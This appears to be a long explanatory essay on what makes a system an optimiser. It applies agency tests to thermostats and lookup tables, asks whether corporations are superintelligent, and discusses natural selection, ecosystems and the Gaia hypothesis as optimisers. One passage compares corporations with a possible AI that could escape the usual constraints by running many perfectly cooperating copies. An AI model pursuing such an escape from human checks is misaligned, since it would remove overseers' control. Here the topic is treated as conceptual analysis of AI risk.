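The proof assumes that the agent sees the whole state of a finite environment, that the environment's rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. It assumes nothing about how the agent works inside. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results need not have a world model, however good it is at achieving them. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), a follow-up, extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment.

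"Contain" here means only that the information can be recovered from the agent's choices. The agent might not store it in a separate place or search through it. The theorem therefore supports the idea that competent agents must know a lot about the world, but it doesn't show that they meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

### The thermostat

A thermostat is simple enough to put through all these tests.

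| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Internal search | Fails | It compares no options |
| Control | Passes | It acts on the room and responds to what happens |
| Intentional stance | Borderline | Either stance gives a short, adequate description |
| Agent or device | Borderline | "Heat when it's cold" and "keep it near 20 °C" are about equally simple |
| Causal test | Fails alone | It doesn't adapt if the heater starts to cool the room |
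| Goal-directedness score | Can reach the maximum | Its choices fit the goal perfectly in a simple model |
| World-model theorem | Doesn't apply | It can't pursue goals with several steps |

The score of 0.69 comes from a model in which the room is either too cold or too warm, and the right heater setting always moves it towards 20 °C. If an electrician crosses the wires, so that the "on" signal turns the heater off and the "off" signal turns it on, the thermostat makes a cold room colder and a warm room warmer. It still scores 0.69 because its effect on the room is as consistent as before, though now in the wrong direction. It fails the causal test because it never adapts to the crossed wires. A thermostat that detected the problem and learned to reverse its signals could pass.

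Kenton and colleagues add that a thermostat passes the causal test if we include the people who designed it, since they would have built it differently if heaters cooled rooms. They think simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them. This seems right for the thermostat, but a bottle cap would also pass if we included its designer, so we would again need to distinguish optimisers from the things they produce.

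### Hidden search, lookup tables and trivial goals

A system can do well without searching if most of the computation happened earlier, during training. *Orthogonality is Expensive* explains that training can produce a network that maps a situation directly to an action, which takes less computation than searching for a plan each time. The network is also less flexible, because a policy that is ideal for one reward may do badly if the reward changes. AlphaGo's policy network works this way, so it appears not to be an optimiser under the internal-search definition.

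However, we can't be sure of that from its design. Richens and colleagues cite evidence that networks built without a model of the world or a planning procedure sometimes learn one anyway. Someone applying the internal-search definition would have to find out what the trained network does and decide how closely a calculation must resemble search to count.

A lookup table that stored what a chess program would do in every possible situation would play exactly the same moves without searching, so tests that depend only on behaviour can't distinguish the two. The table could even pass the causal test if it included responses to information that the world had changed, and a competent enough table would satisfy the world-model theorem.

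Defenders of the internal-search definition can reply that the table, like the bottle cap, is a product of optimisation, because something had to search for the answers. That is true, but the table would still beat you at chess. If we care about what a system will do to us, when the search happened doesn't seem to matter.

The reply works better for real systems. If there are ten possible observations at each step, a table covering every sequence of 20 observations needs 10<sup>20</sup> rows. Nobody could build such a table for a complicated environment, and a smaller one has no output for the situations it leaves out. A system that handles that many situations in limited space must compute at least some of its answers, although it might use formulas instead of a search, as Demski's missile does.

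Another objection is that any behaviour maximises some utility function. If a brick scores 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, it always gets the highest possible score. Hubinger and colleagues accept that even bricks and bottle caps have objectives in this sense, but say that knowing about them is neither interesting nor useful. The objection shows that maximising a utility function doesn't by itself distinguish agents from everything else.

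The brick example doesn't show that all talk of goals is empty, and the tests exclude the brick in several ways. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective inside the system that guides its search. In the comparison by Orseau and colleagues, giving the brick the goal of doing exactly what it does saves nothing, as with Yudkowsky's coin flips. The brick also fails the causal test because it wouldn't behave differently if its behaviour had different effects.

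*Measuring Goal-Directedness* avoids the problem by letting users leave a system's own actions out of its possible goals. If they include the actions, every system that never acts at random can get the maximum score. Measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore not be very informative. Users still have to choose which of the remaining variables to include, and they may miss the one the system is aiming at.

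A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead suggested excluding any utility function that at some point stops distinguishing between possible futures. This would rule out a table whose only goal is to be a table. The commenter admitted that a strict version might forbid indifference between any two outcomes, which would disqualify a chess player who doesn't mind how they win.

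## Whether corporations and other human collectives are already superintelligent

A company passes tests for an optimiser that a thermostat fails, because its employees compare plans and change them when circumstances change. But for a company to be a superintelligence, thousands of people working together would have to greatly outperform a single person in nearly every field.

### The case that they are

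Weyl thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to the Harvard Gazette, he argued in a November 2025 talk that corporations, democracies, religions and cultures have capabilities that individuals lack. But an extra capability isn't by itself evidence of intelligence, since two people can carry a sofa that neither could lift alone. Weyl's better examples are about information. One is Kaizen, a system that Japan introduced after the Second World War. It gave factory workers carefully chosen facts about the whole production process and their own part in it, and they became better at improving their own steps without having to understand the entire car.

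His other main idea is common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", every onlooker can see that the emperor is naked, but they don't realise that the others see it too until a child laughs in public. The crowd can then act together, although nobody has learned anything new about the emperor. Weyl blames government censorship in China and polarising social media in the West for damaging groups' ability to act together in this way.

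Weyl uses the Gaia hypothesis as a model, and asks people to think of superintelligence as a collective system that regulates itself and includes the natural environment. He says that digital systems become dangerous when we separate them from people, because they then lack the feedback that maintains homeostasis. For him, an intelligent system is mainly one that monitors its own functioning and responds to new information with an internal logic. This standard doesn't compare the system with humans, and a thermostat that checks its own sensor for faults would partly meet it.

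Weyl is less clear about whether humanity as a whole already qualifies. Harvard Law School's *How to be the Superintelligence You've Been Waiting For* (2025), the abstract for his talk, describes religions, corporations, markets and democracies as "the real superintelligences", then invites the audience to imagine *becoming* a self-aware global one. Twelve days later, according to Columbia Data Science Institute's *Why Glen Weyl Says Superintelligence Is Already Here and It's Social*, he told another audience that "we are the superintelligence". His practical aim is to persuade engineers to design AI as part of human institutions instead of as a rival to them, which they could do without agreeing that institutions or humanity are superintelligent.

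Earlier writers were more worried about corporations than Weyl is. Kuipers (2012) thought the risk of robots taking over was very small, but that few people recognised that corporations are artificial intelligent agents already sharing the planet with us. In a talk in December 2017, the science fiction writer Charles Stross called corporations "slow AIs". According to Boing Boing's *LLCs are slow AIs* (2017), he thinks corporations show what happens when we build machines that put one kind of growth above every moral consideration. He suspects that technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are really afraid of the businesses they nominally control.

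Ted Chiang, another science fiction writer, published a similar argument that month in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. *Ted Chiang on the similarities* quotes him as saying that we have already built dangerous machines and "we just call them corporations". He complains that corporations lack remorse and insight. But a company could pursue profit without remorse and still be stupid, so his argument is more about motives than ability. *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017) reproduces a passage in which Chiang also calls superintelligence "such a poorly defined notion" that it could take almost any form, so he is hardly claiming that corporations meet a definition of it.

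Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), a reply to Chiang, agrees that corporations and future superintelligences are both "non-human optimizers" and will therefore have some things in common. It warns that these similarities are few and that taking the comparison too far leads to serious mistakes.

The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make a stronger case about ability. Their *Behold the AI shoggoth* (2023) describes markets and bureaucracies as much older cousins of large language models. Their later essay *AI as social technology* explains the resemblance through "coarse-grainings", summaries that leave out most of the detail. Prices are an example. If frost kills half the coffee trees in Brazil, no planner could tell each coffee drinker how much to cut back, but the price rises and millions of people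 drink less without ever hearing about the frost.

Farrell and Shalizi say that such institutions have made collective problem-solving possible on an unprecedented scale, but they deny that markets, bureaucracies or current AI systems have anything we could reasonably call intentionality. People have long talked about nations and markets as if they were individual agents with plans of their own, and Farrell and Shalizi think much of today's talk about AI borrows from this habit. Their account supports Weyl on what collectives can do, but it doesn't support the view that markets have wants.

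*Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* tries to answer Muehlhauser's objection that organisations are too narrow, because none is as good as a human at everything from social manipulation to composing music. The post replies that we should judge an organisation only on skills relevant to its goals. By that standard, an oil company's inability to write a symphony doesn't count against it.

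This rule is too generous. A chess program needs no skill except chess, so the rule would make Stockfish broadly superintelligent, and perhaps a pocket calculator too. The post's other argument is harder to dismiss. It counts an organisation's computers as part of the organisation, so the size of human skulls doesn't limit how much thinking the organisation can do.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

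Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* excludes companies and the scientific community from its definition of superintelligence. Bostrom granted that they can do things no individual can, but said that they aren't intellects and that they do much worse than a human brain in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His later category of collective superintelligence excludes them too, because it requires a system to far outperform every existing group.

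Whether a company is an "intellect" depends largely on how we use the word, but we can check how well it does in a given field. Yudkowsky's Arbital article *Corporations vs. superintelligences* explains that the results are uneven because a corporation can do far better than any of its members only when many people can work on parts of a task at the same time. Otherwise, it does about as well as a capable individual.

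Aircraft design divides well because one team can work on the wing while another works on the landing gear, provided they agree on how the parts will fit together. Boeing can probably design a far better passenger aircraft than any one of its engineers could alone. Some computing problems, which programmers call "embarrassingly parallel", divide even more cleanly, into pieces that need almost no coordination.

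Go doesn't divide like this. Arbital gives the example of a company the size of Microsoft trying to play it in 2010, when the best human players could still beat every program. The company could find its strongest player and let that person choose the moves, but it probably wouldn't play much better than that person would alone, so it would lose to the world champion. If it hired the champion, it would play about as well as the champion.

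Microsoft hosted an online chess game between Garry Kasparov and a team called the World from June to October 1999. Kasparov played White, and anyone with an internet connection could vote on Black's moves, with about a day for each move. The World played whichever move got the most votes. Four strong young players recommended moves, and voters discussed the position on a public forum. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part. Kasparov won when the World resigned after his 62nd move.

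The result fits Arbital's argument, but it doesn't show that the World was weak. Kasparov said he had put more effort into this game than into any other. The World played far better than its average voter could have, partly because it usually followed the recommendations of one adviser, Irina Krush. It may also have been at a disadvantage because Kasparov could read its analysis on the forum. We can't tell from one game how much better the voters would have played if they had been organised differently.

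Adding people helps less when a task needs one good idea. Suppose the quality of people's plans follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If ten people each suggest a plan and we use the best one, its expected quality is about 115. With a thousand people it is about 132, and with a million it is about 149. Going from one person to ten adds 15 points, while going from ten to a million adds only 33. Even these figures are optimistic, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. Somebody also has to recognise the best plan, and a manager who can't tell it from the fiftieth best will gain little from asking so many people.

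A similar limit applies to speed. If a job would take one person 100 days, and 10 of those days consist of steps that have to happen one after another, a thousand people still need slightly more than 10 days. AISafety.info, an online guide to AI safety, says that no number of people could program an operating system in one minute. It also says it is doubtful that ten thousand average physicists could have invented general relativity, as Einstein did. The claim about physicists is plausible, but it is a guess about history that nobody can test.

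A commenter on the AISafety.info article thought it underestimated what organisation can achieve. The commenter agreed that people working separately on the same problem are limited in the way the calculation suggests, but saw no reason why a sufficiently clever organisation of human-level minds couldn't imitate a greater mind, with more depth or even more speed. The claim about speed seems wrong for any task in which each step has to wait for a person. The claim about depth is harder to rule out, because a brain can think of things that no neuron could, so parts can add up to something cleverer than themselves. But neurons can exchange signals many times a second, whereas colleagues have to explain things to each other in words.

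### Whether outsiders can see a better strategy

An agent passes Arbital's efficiency test if humans can't predict its mistakes, and corporations fail. If somebody claims that a company could raise its future profits by 10% by doing something differently, we can't dismiss the claim just because the company hasn't done it. Arbital's example is a company whose share price rises as soon as it fires its chief executive. Many investors may have known for years that the chief executive was a mistake.

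The investors' knowledge doesn't correct the mistake because trading shares is different from running the company. Suppose a company would be worth £110 a share under a competent boss but is worth £100 under the present one. If everyone expects the present boss to stay, £100 is the efficient price even though the company is run inefficiently, and an ordinary investor can't profit from knowing about the other £10.

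A price rise after one dismissal is weak evidence on its own, since investors can be wrong about the new boss too. Arbital argues more generally that economists have no theory that predicts corporations will be efficient. If they were, a customer could get the best design any human could imagine just by writing a contract that paid enough for it, and nobody expects this to work.

Companies could try to combine what their employees know through an internal prediction market, where employees bet on questions such as whether a product will be ready on time. The odds give management a forecast, but even with a good forecast, the company still has to decide what to do. Arbital says that very few companies use these markets, perhaps because the forecasts often embarrass overconfident managers.

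Arbital concludes that corporations aren't superintelligences because they aren't efficient. Bostrom's definition is less strict and allows a few blind spots. But the corporate mistakes that outsiders notice are often strategic, and strategy is too important to count as a minor exception, so corporations seem to fail Bostrom's definition too.

### Whether efficiency is the right threshold

The commenter who objected to this threshold accepted that corporations might not be superintelligences on Bostrom's definition, but complained that this has little bearing on why people bring corporations up. In the commenter's view, getting an organisation to pursue the right goals is much like getting an AI to do so, and many solutions to one problem might help with the other. The commenter considered the AI problem much more important, and would have thought so even if corporations were efficient.

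The same comment argued that people think better about AI when they imagine an idealised corporation than an idealised human, though neither is a great model. It also claimed that assuming an AI is smarter than us in every way makes the safety problem easier. The commenter preferred to begin with an AI whose mistakes an average college graduate couldn't predict. This might be harder because such an AI could be very capable and still make serious errors that an expert would have caught.

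The reply defended efficiency as a way to tell superintelligences from corporations, but conceded that people often assume efficiency when a weaker property would be enough for their argument. It added that an AI that is efficient in no domain isn't relevant, because it couldn't even play superhuman chess.

The commenter was asking about systems with uneven abilities, so the chess example doesn't show that danger begins at general efficiency. But even if an AI could become dangerous well before it was generally efficient, corporations wouldn't be equally dangerous, because an AI with the same average ability could be much faster or easier to copy.

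### Human members and outside rivals

Stross's picture of a machine devoted to growth leaves out the people inside it. An executive may turn down a profitable plan because it could lead to a personal lawsuit or would mean working every weekend. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* accepts that some corporations, such as tobacco companies, have acted psychopathically towards outsiders. But even a tobacco company consists of people who might balk at turning everyone, themselves included, into paperclips. This is a good reason not to expect a corporation to exterminate humanity on purpose. It is much less reassuring about harms that fall mostly on outsiders, which are the harms Chiang and Stross had in mind.

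Corporations also have rivals of similar ability. They need trading partners, and governments can punish their managers personally. Arbital gives the example of a company that assassinates a rival's chief executive. The company might benefit, but the people who took the legal risk wouldn't receive all of the gain, so they have less reason to do it. An AI might escape these constraints if it could run many copies of itself that cooperated perfectly and acted faster than anyone could respond.

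Some people instead use the analogy to argue that AI is safe. The researcher Katja Grace argued that the track record of corporations is a reason to doubt the basic case for AI risk. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations* replies that she chose the wrong collectives, because the governments of the United States and China are much larger and more powerful than any company. Governments also built the world's nuclear arsenals. Arbital rejects the inference whichever collective we choose. A harmless precedent is reassuring only if the new thing shares the features that kept the precedent harmless. Collectives work at human speed and are staffed by humans, and these are two of the ways in which a superintelligent AI might differ from them most.

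### Disagreements about the word and about the world

Weyl calls a collective superintelligent if it can do things that its members can't do alone, whereas Bostrom requires an intellect with much broader abilities. They could therefore agree on everything Boeing can and can't do and still disagree about whether to call it superintelligent. Weyl's definition does make the word less useful for distinguishing a future AI from the companies building it.

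How much corporations gain from growing is an empirical question. One commenter on *Intelligence explosion in organizations* cited research suggesting that corporations suffer from severe diminishing returns. Another answered, "Yet they rule the world anyway." Both can be right, because a large company can waste a lot of its employees' effort and still have more money and influence than anyone it deals with. Such a company would be powerful without being especially intelligent, which is the distinction Hanson wanted Yudkowsky to draw.

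People also disagree about whether corporations can make themselves smarter. Arbital argues that they show little interest in doing so and could do little if they tried, since they can't redesign their employees' brains, and attempts at something similar tend to produce more bureaucracy. *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* replies that a company can raise money, buy computers and pay for AI research. Arbital's assessment assumes that nearly all of a corporation's intelligence comes from humans, which is already false for some tasks. Another commenter on the post pointed out that high-frequency trading systems, which buy and sell shares automatically, are so fast that the speed of light has begun to limit them.

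If a company gave most of its research and management to AI systems, human brains would limit less of what it did. It could then become superintelligent while legally remaining a corporation. Yudkowsky could fairly respond that the AI was doing the work, while a critic like Stross could argue that the company still decided the work's purpose.

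## Whether natural selection optimises, and whether it can act on ecosystems or planets

Unlike a company, natural selection has no planner, but Yudkowsky counts it as an optimisation process, the first ever to exist. *Stupidity of Evolution*, by Vladimir_Nesov, Yudkowsky and Grognor, calls evolution an "optimizer without a brain". Natural selection has produced eyes and wings, which help their owners reproduce and would almost never form from matter arranged at random.

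Yudkowsky's *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)* (2007) uses the plural "evolutions" because each species has its own. Fox evolution works against rabbit evolution, and when snakes evolve a better venom, lions gain nothing. So even if evolution optimises foxes and rabbits separately, it doesn't follow that anything optimises the two together.

### Why Yudkowsky calls evolution slow

Suppose the carriers of a mutation leave 1 + s times as many offspring as everyone else. In a population of N, a mutation that spreads takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations to reach everyone. With an advantage of 3% and a population of 100,000, that is 768 generations. With an advantage of 1% and a population of a million, it is 2,763 generations, or nearly 70,000 years for a species with a generation time of 25 years. But helpful mutations usually die out by chance while they are rare. The probability of spreading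 is only about 2s, so a mutation with a 3% advantage disappears about 94% of the time.

Adaptations with several parts take longer still. Suppose mutation B gives a 5% advantage, but only to animals that already have mutation A. While 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05% and its chance of spreading is 0.1%. B is therefore unlikely to spread until A is common. A has to spread through whatever advantage it gives without B, because its future usefulness doesn't help it spread now. A programmer, by contrast, can write both parts in one afternoon, because she can see that A will be useful once B exists.

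A reader of the essay replied that blind trial and error can still be worthwhile if each trial uses few enough resources. This seems right and is compatible with Yudkowsky's view. Evolution has run an enormous number of trials, so its total effect can be huge even though each trial achieves very little. It does badly on Yudkowsky's definition of intelligence, which requires efficiency, but well on a plain count of bits.

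### The speed limit and its corrections

In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to calculate how much useful information evolution could maintain in a genome. If two parents have 16 children and only two survive to breed, selection has kept one child in eight, which amounts to 3 bits of information. He estimated that mammals get about 1 bit per generation, shared across the whole gene pool.

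Selection also has to remove copying errors, which occur in mammals about once per hundred million DNA bases per generation. Yudkowsky assumed that removing each harmful mutation takes one death on average. A mild mutation kills a smaller share of its carriers than a severe one, but it spreads to more animals first. On that assumption, 1 bit of selection can protect about a hundred million bases. Each base holds 2 bits, so the meaningful part of the human genome would have to fit into 25 megabytes.

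Yudkowsky wrote a simulation to check this, and the results didn't match. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection could support grew as the inverse square of the mutation rate. LessWrong's summary of the discussion explains the mistake. Even if every mutation has to be removed by a death, one death can remove many mutations, because the animals with the largest number of harmful mutations are the most likely to die. If animals carry 10,000 harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the number varies from one animal to another by about 100, the square root of 10,000. Eliminating the half with more mutations then lowers the average by roughly 100.

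The inverse square of the mammalian error rate gives a limit of roughly 10<sup>16</sup> bases, over three million times the length of the human genome and too high to matter in practice. However, the simulation was generous to evolution in assuming that selection always eliminates exactly the least fit half. Yudkowsky withdrew his calculation and suggested relying instead on the biologist George Williams's 1966 argument that most selection maintains what a species already has, and on the finding that humans have only about 25,000 protein-coding genes.

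A related dispute is about how fast new information can accumulate. Worden (2022), in *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, defends a limit he first derived in 1995. If each pair has N offspring on average, the species can gain at most about log<sub>2</sub>(N/2) bits per generation over the long run. Worden counts only information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. A species in which everyone has blue eyes has one bit more than a species split evenly between blue and brown.

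The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, each of the G bits in a genome is either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good ones. The population gains about 1 bit per generation if it reproduces asexually and about √G bits if it reproduces sexually, which is 10,000 for a genome of a hundred million bits.

Worden objects that fitness doesn't add up like this. If an organism needs a chain of chemical reactions, every enzyme in the chain has to work, so the effects of the genes multiply. But in MacKay's model the fitter half of the population survives, so only the ranking matters, and multiplying equal factors ranks organisms in the same order as adding them. Multiplication alone therefore doesn't support Worden's limit. His objection is stronger for parts that are useless until several others are in place, because most single changes then make no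 difference to the ranking.

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a more general bound. It defines information by comparing the outcomes of evolution with those of neutral evolution, in which mutation and chance operate but selection doesn't. Neutral evolution supplies the baseline that Yudkowsky's measure needs, and a biologist can calculate it for a simple model. For example, among 100,000 organisms that each carry one copy of every gene, a new mutation with a 3% advantage has a probability of about 0.06 of taking over, compared with 0.00001 if it had no effect. By the paper's formula, selection has contributed about 0.67 bits, averaged over the cases where the mutation succeeds and where it fails.

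Their bound on the information gained in one generation is

ΔD ≤ kN⟨C⟩

N is the population size. C measures how much fitness varies between organisms, and the brackets mean its expected value. k is 1 for asexual species, and 2 for sexual species if selection acts on both parents. If half of an asexual population leaves 1.1 times the average number of offspring and the other half leaves 0.9 times the average, C is about 0.0072 bits. A population of 1,000 could then gain at most about 7.2 bits in a generation.

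Worden's limit is tighter because his model leaves out chance, which in effect assumes strong selection. Hledík and colleagues found that strong selection can gain as little as one bit per unit of C, while weak selection can gain up to N bits. Weak selection on many genes also maintains information efficiently. In one simulation, 40 organisms with 1,000 genes needed only 0.0012 bits per generation to maintain 88 bits. Evolution therefore has a speed limit, but "one bit per generation" isn't a general law. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point about foresight, which never depended on the number.

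### Whether selection maximises fitness

To call selection an optimiser, we also need to say what it optimises. The obvious candidate is fitness, and the usual support for this is a theorem that the statistician R. A. Fisher published in 1930. Grafen (2020) explains in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection* that the theorem covers only the part of the change in average fitness due to selection. That part equals the additive genetic variance in fitness, which is roughly the variation that offspring reliably inherit.

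In the earlier population, half leave 1.1 times the average number of offspring and half leave 0.9 times, so the variance is 0.01. If offspring are identical to their parents, the better type makes up 55% of the next generation, and average fitness rises by 0.01, as the theorem predicts, to 0.55 × 1.1 + 0.45 × 0.9 = 1.01. But if crowding or a colder climate also cuts everyone's offspring by 2%, average fitness falls to about 0.99 despite selection. Fisher's model had terms for a deteriorating environment and for crowding, and Grafen adds others, including one for the new variation that mutation supplies. Selection's contribution never lowers average fitness, because a variance can't be negative, but average fitness can still fall for as long as the other terms outweigh that contribution.

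A separate question is whether individual organisms behave as if they were trying to maximise their fitness. Grafen has spent much of his career trying to show that they do, by deriving it from the mathematics of gene frequencies. The philosopher Samir Okasha is more doubtful. He argues that treating organisms as agents with a goal makes sense only under certain conditions, such as when an organism's traits all serve the same end.

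Sickle-cell disease shows that selection can maximise a population's average fitness without giving most individuals the fittest combination of genes. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, and two copies cause the disease. Suppose people with no copies have a fitness of 0.9, people with one copy 1, and people with two copies 0.2. Selection leads to a stable population in which about 79% of people have no copies, about 20% have one and about 1% have two. Average fitness is then as high as random mating allows, but most people have lower fitness than they would with one copy, because parents with one copy each can also have children with none or two.

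For Yudkowsky's purposes, selection only has to produce outcomes that rank much higher than the neutral baseline, even if it never reaches a maximum. It does this for the traits of organisms. The dispute over fitness matters more when someone infers that whatever evolution has produced must be the best available.

### Evolution and learning

Yudkowsky's contrast between evolution and a programmer treats evolution as equally blind throughout its history. Watson and Szathmáry disagree in *How Can Evolution Learn?* (2016). They argue that formal results now connect evolution with learning theory, which explains how a system that improves in small steps can use past experience to do better in future.

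Watson (2016), in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?*, gives the example of an animal that would benefit from being taller. If its four legs vary independently, it needs several mutations, and the intermediate stages with legs of different lengths may be worse than the original. If one mutation can lengthen all four legs together, a single step is an improvement. Past selection can determine whether the legs vary together, because mutations also alter how genes regulate one another. Training a neural network strengthens or weakens its connections in whichever direction increases the reward. Watson argues that selection changes the connections between genes in the same way, with fitness in place of reward, so a species can get better at evolving.

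This looks like foresight, which selection isn't supposed to have. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, suggest how it could happen without any. If past environments had something in common, selection may favour a pattern of development that captures the common structure, and not just the particular bodies that did well. That pattern then helps in a new environment with the same structure. But selection may instead favour quick fixes that work only in past environments. Animals whose ancestors had always needed matching legs would have the right kind of variation for growing taller, but they might adapt badly if they needed long hind legs and short front ones.

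The comparison supports a higher opinion of evolution than Yudkowsky's, but it doesn't show that evolution has the abilities he attributed to the programmer. Watson says that evolution doesn't think ahead. He calls it "very smart" for having found good building blocks, whereas Yudkowsky calls it stupid because it needed so many generations to find them. *Toward a theory of evolution as multilevel learning* (Vanchurin, Wolf and colleagues, 2022) goes further than Watson and tries to derive natural selection from the dynamics of learning.

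### Why selection on individuals need not benefit an ecosystem

Trees in a dense forest put a lot of energy into their trunks because a short tree gets little light. If every tree were half as tall, the forest could catch the same sunlight with much less wood. But one taller mutant would shade its neighbours and leave more seeds, and the forest would grow tall again. Selection has made each tree good at competing, but the forest as a whole uses more wood than it needs to catch the light.

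Cooperation that benefits everybody is vulnerable in the same way. Suppose the microbes in a pond all release an enzyme that makes food available. A mutant "cheater" then appears that eats the food without making the enzyme, and so leaves 5% more offspring than the others. If one microbe in a thousand is initially a cheater, cheaters become the majority after about 142 generations, even if the whole population grows more slowly as a result. This is consistent with Fisher's theorem, in which the loss of the enzyme counts as a deterioration of the environment.

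Selection can favour cooperation if groups also compete with one another. For example, a pond full of cheaters might die out and be recolonised from a pond of cooperators. Biologists were very sceptical of this idea in the 1970s, but Meynell and Lopez write in *Gaia* that theories of selection on several levels at once have since become respectable. Such theories still require a population of groups that vary and reproduce.

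In 2000 William Swenson, David Sloan Wilson and Roberta Elias reported experiments in which they created such a population. They grew a small plant, *Arabidopsis thaliana*, in pots of sterilised soil with a little natural soil and its microbes added. They weighed the plants and used soil from the pots with the heaviest ones to start the next round. In a separate line they did the same with the lightest. The seeds came from a common stock every time, so the plants could not evolve. Over many rounds the two lines diverged, although plant weights fluctuated a lot from round to round. A similar experiment on pond microbes produced lines that differed in acidity.

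These results show that whole communities can vary, pass on some of their differences and respond to selection. They don't show that this happens much in nature, because the experimenters provided the separate pots, the transfers and the goal. A forest has no clear boundary, and it doesn't produce young forests that inherit its mixture of species. The experiments also don't show what a pot passed on, which might have been an arrangement of thousands of species or just one helpful bacterium. A way of measuring selection on groups would help, and *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (Peck, 2025) proposes one based on how much information organisms and their environments contain about each other.

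### Adaptation without selection

Some biologists argue that an ecosystem could become organised without any competition between ecosystems. In *Natural Induction*, Buckley, Lewens and colleagues (2024) modelled a network whose connections give way slightly under stress. After each occasional disturbance, the network settles into a state where the forces on it balance. The strained connections then yield a little, which makes similar states easier to reach after the next disturbance. After many disturbances, the network tends to settle into states with much less strain than at first, although nothing rewards it for doing so.

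*Evolution by natural induction* (Watson, Levin and Lewens, 2025) lists ecosystems among the biological systems that meet the basic conditions for natural induction. If this is right, an ecosystem might become better organised with experience even though it has no rival ecosystems. But so far this is only a claim about what ecosystems could do. A state with little strain also needn't be good for the organisms in it. For example, a lake choked with algae might be very stable but have hardly any fish.

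Other researchers propose that ecosystems maximise a physical quantity. One candidate is power, the rate at which a system captures and uses energy. Another is entropy production, the rate at which energy becomes spread out and less useful, as sunlight does when it turns into low-grade heat.

Heat flowing from the tropics to the poles shows how such a maximum could arise. Suppose the temperature difference would be 60 degrees if no heat flowed, and each unit of flow reduces it by one degree. The power available to drive winds is roughly proportional to the flow multiplied by the remaining difference. It is zero when no heat flows and when the flow reaches 60, which makes the temperatures equal. Flows of 20, 30 and 40 give products of 800, 900 and 800. Entropy production peaks at nearly the same flow. A maximisation principle therefore predicts a flow of about 30, and measurements could prove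 it wrong.

The evidence for ecosystems is less precise. In *The Gaia hypothesis revisited*, de Castro and Lauer cite research suggesting that large animals have used more and more oxygen per unit of body mass over the last 600 million years, and that mature, diverse ecosystems give off more water vapour and disperse more energy than young or damaged ones. They also say that coral reefs disperse more energy than stromatolites, a much older kind of ecosystem in which microbes build layered mounds.

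These comparisons suggest that energy use tends to rise, but none shows that it reaches a maximum, because nobody has calculated the maximum for a coral reef. De Castro and Lauer also say that systems develop towards greater energy use only until they meet some local limit. Without an independent way to identify that limit, we could explain any ecosystem that stays below the maximum by saying that it has met one, which is like choosing a preference ordering after seeing the outcome.

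Competition between individuals might also explain the trend without any principle about ecosystems. A plant that catches more light usually leaves more offspring, so a field gradually fills with plants that catch more light. Even if ecosystems do maximise power, the maximum may not be good for their members. The tall forest may well use more energy than the short one.

### A planet with no rivals and no offspring

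James Lovelock and the biologist Lynn Margulis described Gaia in 1974 as an adaptive control system that keeps the Earth in homeostasis. Many evolutionary biologists thought this made the planet sound like an organism that selection had designed. W. Ford Doolittle, a molecular biologist, objected in 1981 that selection couldn't maintain the cooperation this would require. Meynell and Lopez quote his argument that the harm from an irresponsible mutant might not be felt for thousands or millions of years, by which time the mutant's descendants would have replaced all the responsible members of the species.

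Richard Dawkins also argued in 1982 that the planet can't be a product of selection. Bodies regulate their temperature well because individuals that did it badly left fewer descendants. For the same to be true of the Earth, there would have to have been many rival planets, most of them now dead because their regulation failed. The successful planets would also have to reproduce by seeding new planets with copies of their life. Dawkins considered whether ordinary selection within one planet could produce global adaptations instead, but doubted that anyone could make a model of this work.

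This is a strong argument against one explanation of planetary regulation, but it doesn't rule out regulation, because a system can have stabilising feedback without being an adaptation. For example, a ball pushed up the side of a valley rolls back to the bottom, and this doesn't depend on competition between valleys.

Meynell and Lopez reply that Dawkins argued against the wrong claim. They distinguish an organism from a "Darwinian individual", which is a member of a population that can undergo natural selection. They argue that the Earth plainly isn't a Darwinian individual but might still be an organism. They compare it with holobionts, such as a human body together with the microbes that live in it. Selection has shaped the parts of a holobiont, whether or not it ever acted on the whole. The comparison shows that something can be an organism without being a Darwinian individual, but it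 is only a partial match for the Earth, because human bodies compete and reproduce and the Earth does not.

### Persistence and repeated resets

Doolittle later changed his mind about what selection requires. In the decade leading up to his book *Darwinizing Gaia* (2024), he argued that evolutionary theory should count persistence as well as reproduction. Species die out and others take over their roles, but a pattern of interaction can last far longer than any of them. The modern nitrogen cycle has lasted around 2.7 billion years, although the organisms that carry out each step have changed a great deal. On Doolittle's view, such patterns can undergo selection because some last and others don't.

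Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, stress that Doolittle wants to show only that the Gaia hypothesis is a legitimate Darwinian claim, not that it is true. They add that he mostly discusses selection by survival, which is selection among many things that exist at the same time. Because there is only one Earth, they prefer to apply sequential selection to the planet, which is selection among successive states of a single system. Timothy Lenton and colleagues defended a version of this in 2018.

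The idea is that life sometimes makes its surroundings less habitable. Most organisms then die, and the survivors start again in a different arrangement. If that one is unstable too, it also collapses. This continues until an arrangement happens to be stable and lasts.

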